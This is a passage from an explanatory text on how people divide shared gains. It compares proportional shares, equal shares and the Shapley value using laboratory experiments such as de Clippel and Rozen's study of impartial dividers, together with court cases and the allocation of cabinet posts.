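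This is some of the most direct evidence that people prefer proportional shares, and neither rule is hard to calculate in this setting. But with two people, the Shapley value always splits the saving equally, so the experiment could not test whether people care about what different subgroups could achieve. The participants also had money at stake, so a large contributor who rejects an equal split may be defending a principle or demanding a larger share. Rejection by a small contributor would be clearer evidence of principle, because an equal split gives the small contributor more than a proportional one.

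### What impartial people choose

de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, removed self-interest by asking people to divide money among three others. The people deciding received a fixed payment whatever they chose. They knew how much each pair of recipients could earn, as well as the total for all three, and no recipient could earn anything alone.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, recipients answered quiz questions to earn objects, such as a left shoe or a bicycle wheel, which had value only in combination with other recipients' objects. In the second, recipients got the same objects at random. In the third, the recipients were imaginary musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio. In total, 286 people made decisions, and de Clippel and Rozen excluded 12 who had divided the money unequally among three identical recipients.

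The table shows average choices in three of the seven games, with every total rescaled to 60 for comparison.

| Game | Equal shares | Shapley value | Quiz version | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient can earn the total with either of the others | 20, 20, 20 | 40, 10, 10 | 26.6, 17.1, 16.3 | 32.5, 13.4, 14.1 |
| Third recipient adds nothing | 20, 20, 20 | 30, 30, 0 | 24.3, 24.4, 11.3 | 24.8, 25.6, 9.5 |
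| Every pair earns something, but some earn more | 20, 20, 20 | 26.7, 20, 13.3 | 22.7, 19.4, 18.0 | 24.9, 19.7, 15.4 |

The first game has the same structure as the earlier prize example with a quota of 4. People gave the indispensable recipient more than an equal share but less than the Shapley value. In the second game, they gave the null player, who had contributed nothing, 19% of the money in the quiz version, 22% in the random version and 16% in the musicians version.

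A simple formula describes the averages well:

share = equal share + δ × (Shapley share − equal share).

δ is the weight on the Shapley value, from 0 for equal shares to 1 for Shapley shares. De Clippel and Rozen estimated it at 0.37 in both the quiz version and the random version, and at 0.61 for the musicians. They proved that, for three recipients who earn nothing alone, every efficient, symmetric and additive rule is a weighted combination of equal shares and Shapley shares. On average, people's choices roughly satisfied all of Shapley's conditions except the one about null players.

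People varied in how much weight they gave each rule. In the quiz version, the formula described 93% of people better than the nucleolus or a rule that favours equality as far as coalitions' outside options allow. That 93% includes people who always chose equal shares, so it does not mean that nearly everyone mixed the two rules.

The average weight was almost the same whether recipients had earned their objects or got them by luck. People may reward a useful role regardless of effort, or those deciding may have treated the quiz as another kind of luck, since they never saw it or how well anyone had done in it. The larger weight for the musicians suggests that context matters, although the musicians' money was also imaginary.

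The experiment shows that impartial people consider what subgroups could earn when they are told those amounts. It cannot show whether they prefer the Shapley value to proportional shares, because the recipients had no sizes on which to base proportional shares. Dividing by stand-alone worth was also impossible because every recipient was worth nothing alone. *Single-Player Coalitions in Cooperative Games* also points out this limitation.

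De Clippel and Rozen contrast their design with earlier experiments by Konow (2000) and by Cappelen and colleagues (2007), in which two people's contributions added up to the total. Each contribution was the amount a person chose to invest multiplied by a rate of return outside that person's control. Here the Shapley value gives each person what that person contributed, which is also the proportional share if size is measured by contribution. If two people each invest 100 and one gets twice the other's rate of return, the disagreement is over whether to divide by investment or by output. These experiments can therefore show what people think deserves a reward, but they cannot distinguish the Shapley value from division by output.

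### Possible reasons for preferring proportional shares

Simplicity cannot explain why anyone would prefer proportional shares to equal ones, because equal shares are easier to calculate and check and require no measure of size. In the experiment by Banker and colleagues, both splits were easy to calculate, so the participants' preference needs another explanation. The obvious candidate is a belief that larger inputs should earn larger returns, though self-interest is also possible.

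Simplicity and lack of information are more convincing reasons for choosing proportional shares over the Shapley value. The Swedish planners had too few reliable estimates to use a more elaborate method, and accountants often use cost drivers because tracking is too expensive. De Clippel and Rozen told people what every subgroup was worth, and many used that information. But these cases differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap is due to information.

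They also cannot separate the effect of simplicity from that of ease of checking, since a rule that needs few figures is usually easy both to calculate and to verify. One could separate the two by having a computer calculate Shapley shares for people who cannot see the underlying figures. If people accepted the shares, the arithmetic would have been the obstacle. If they still objected, the reason might be that they could not check the figures.

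Banker and colleagues describe two court cases that suggest proportional division depends on credible evidence of inputs. In one, two lawyers disagreed about how to divide a fee, and the court ordered an equal split because no official evidence clearly distinguished their contributions. In the other, several companies had contaminated a landfill, and the court divided the clean-up cost according to factors such as the volume and toxicity of each company's waste. Two cases are too few to establish how courts usually decide.

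Large members get more from proportional shares than from equal shares, so they might insist on proportional ones. This probably doesn't fully explain how parties divide cabinet posts, because large parties get less than their proportional share (the small-party bonus). In laboratory experiments, players with more votes couldn't keep a much larger share for long, even when they had a fairness argument for it.

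Custom could explain why large parties do better in real governments than large players do in the laboratory, but so could Cox's theory that individual politicians have bargaining power. Cox's theory predicts that cabinets will be closer to proportional where electoral rules focus on candidates rather than parties, and Cox found evidence that they are. A general custom of dividing by seats would give no reason to expect this difference. The variation that Martin and Vanberg found also makes a universal custom unlikely, although customs could differ from country to country.

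No experiment described here gave impartial people both the members' sizes and the worth of every subgroup. The prize example with a quota of 4 would make a useful test, because B is twice the size of C but has the same effect on every group. Equal shares, the Shapley value and any mixture of the two would pay B and C the same, so an impartial person who paid B more would be rewarding size itself. If people paid B more when the sizes were money invested, but not when they were votes assigned at random, that would be good evidence that they think inputs deserve a return.
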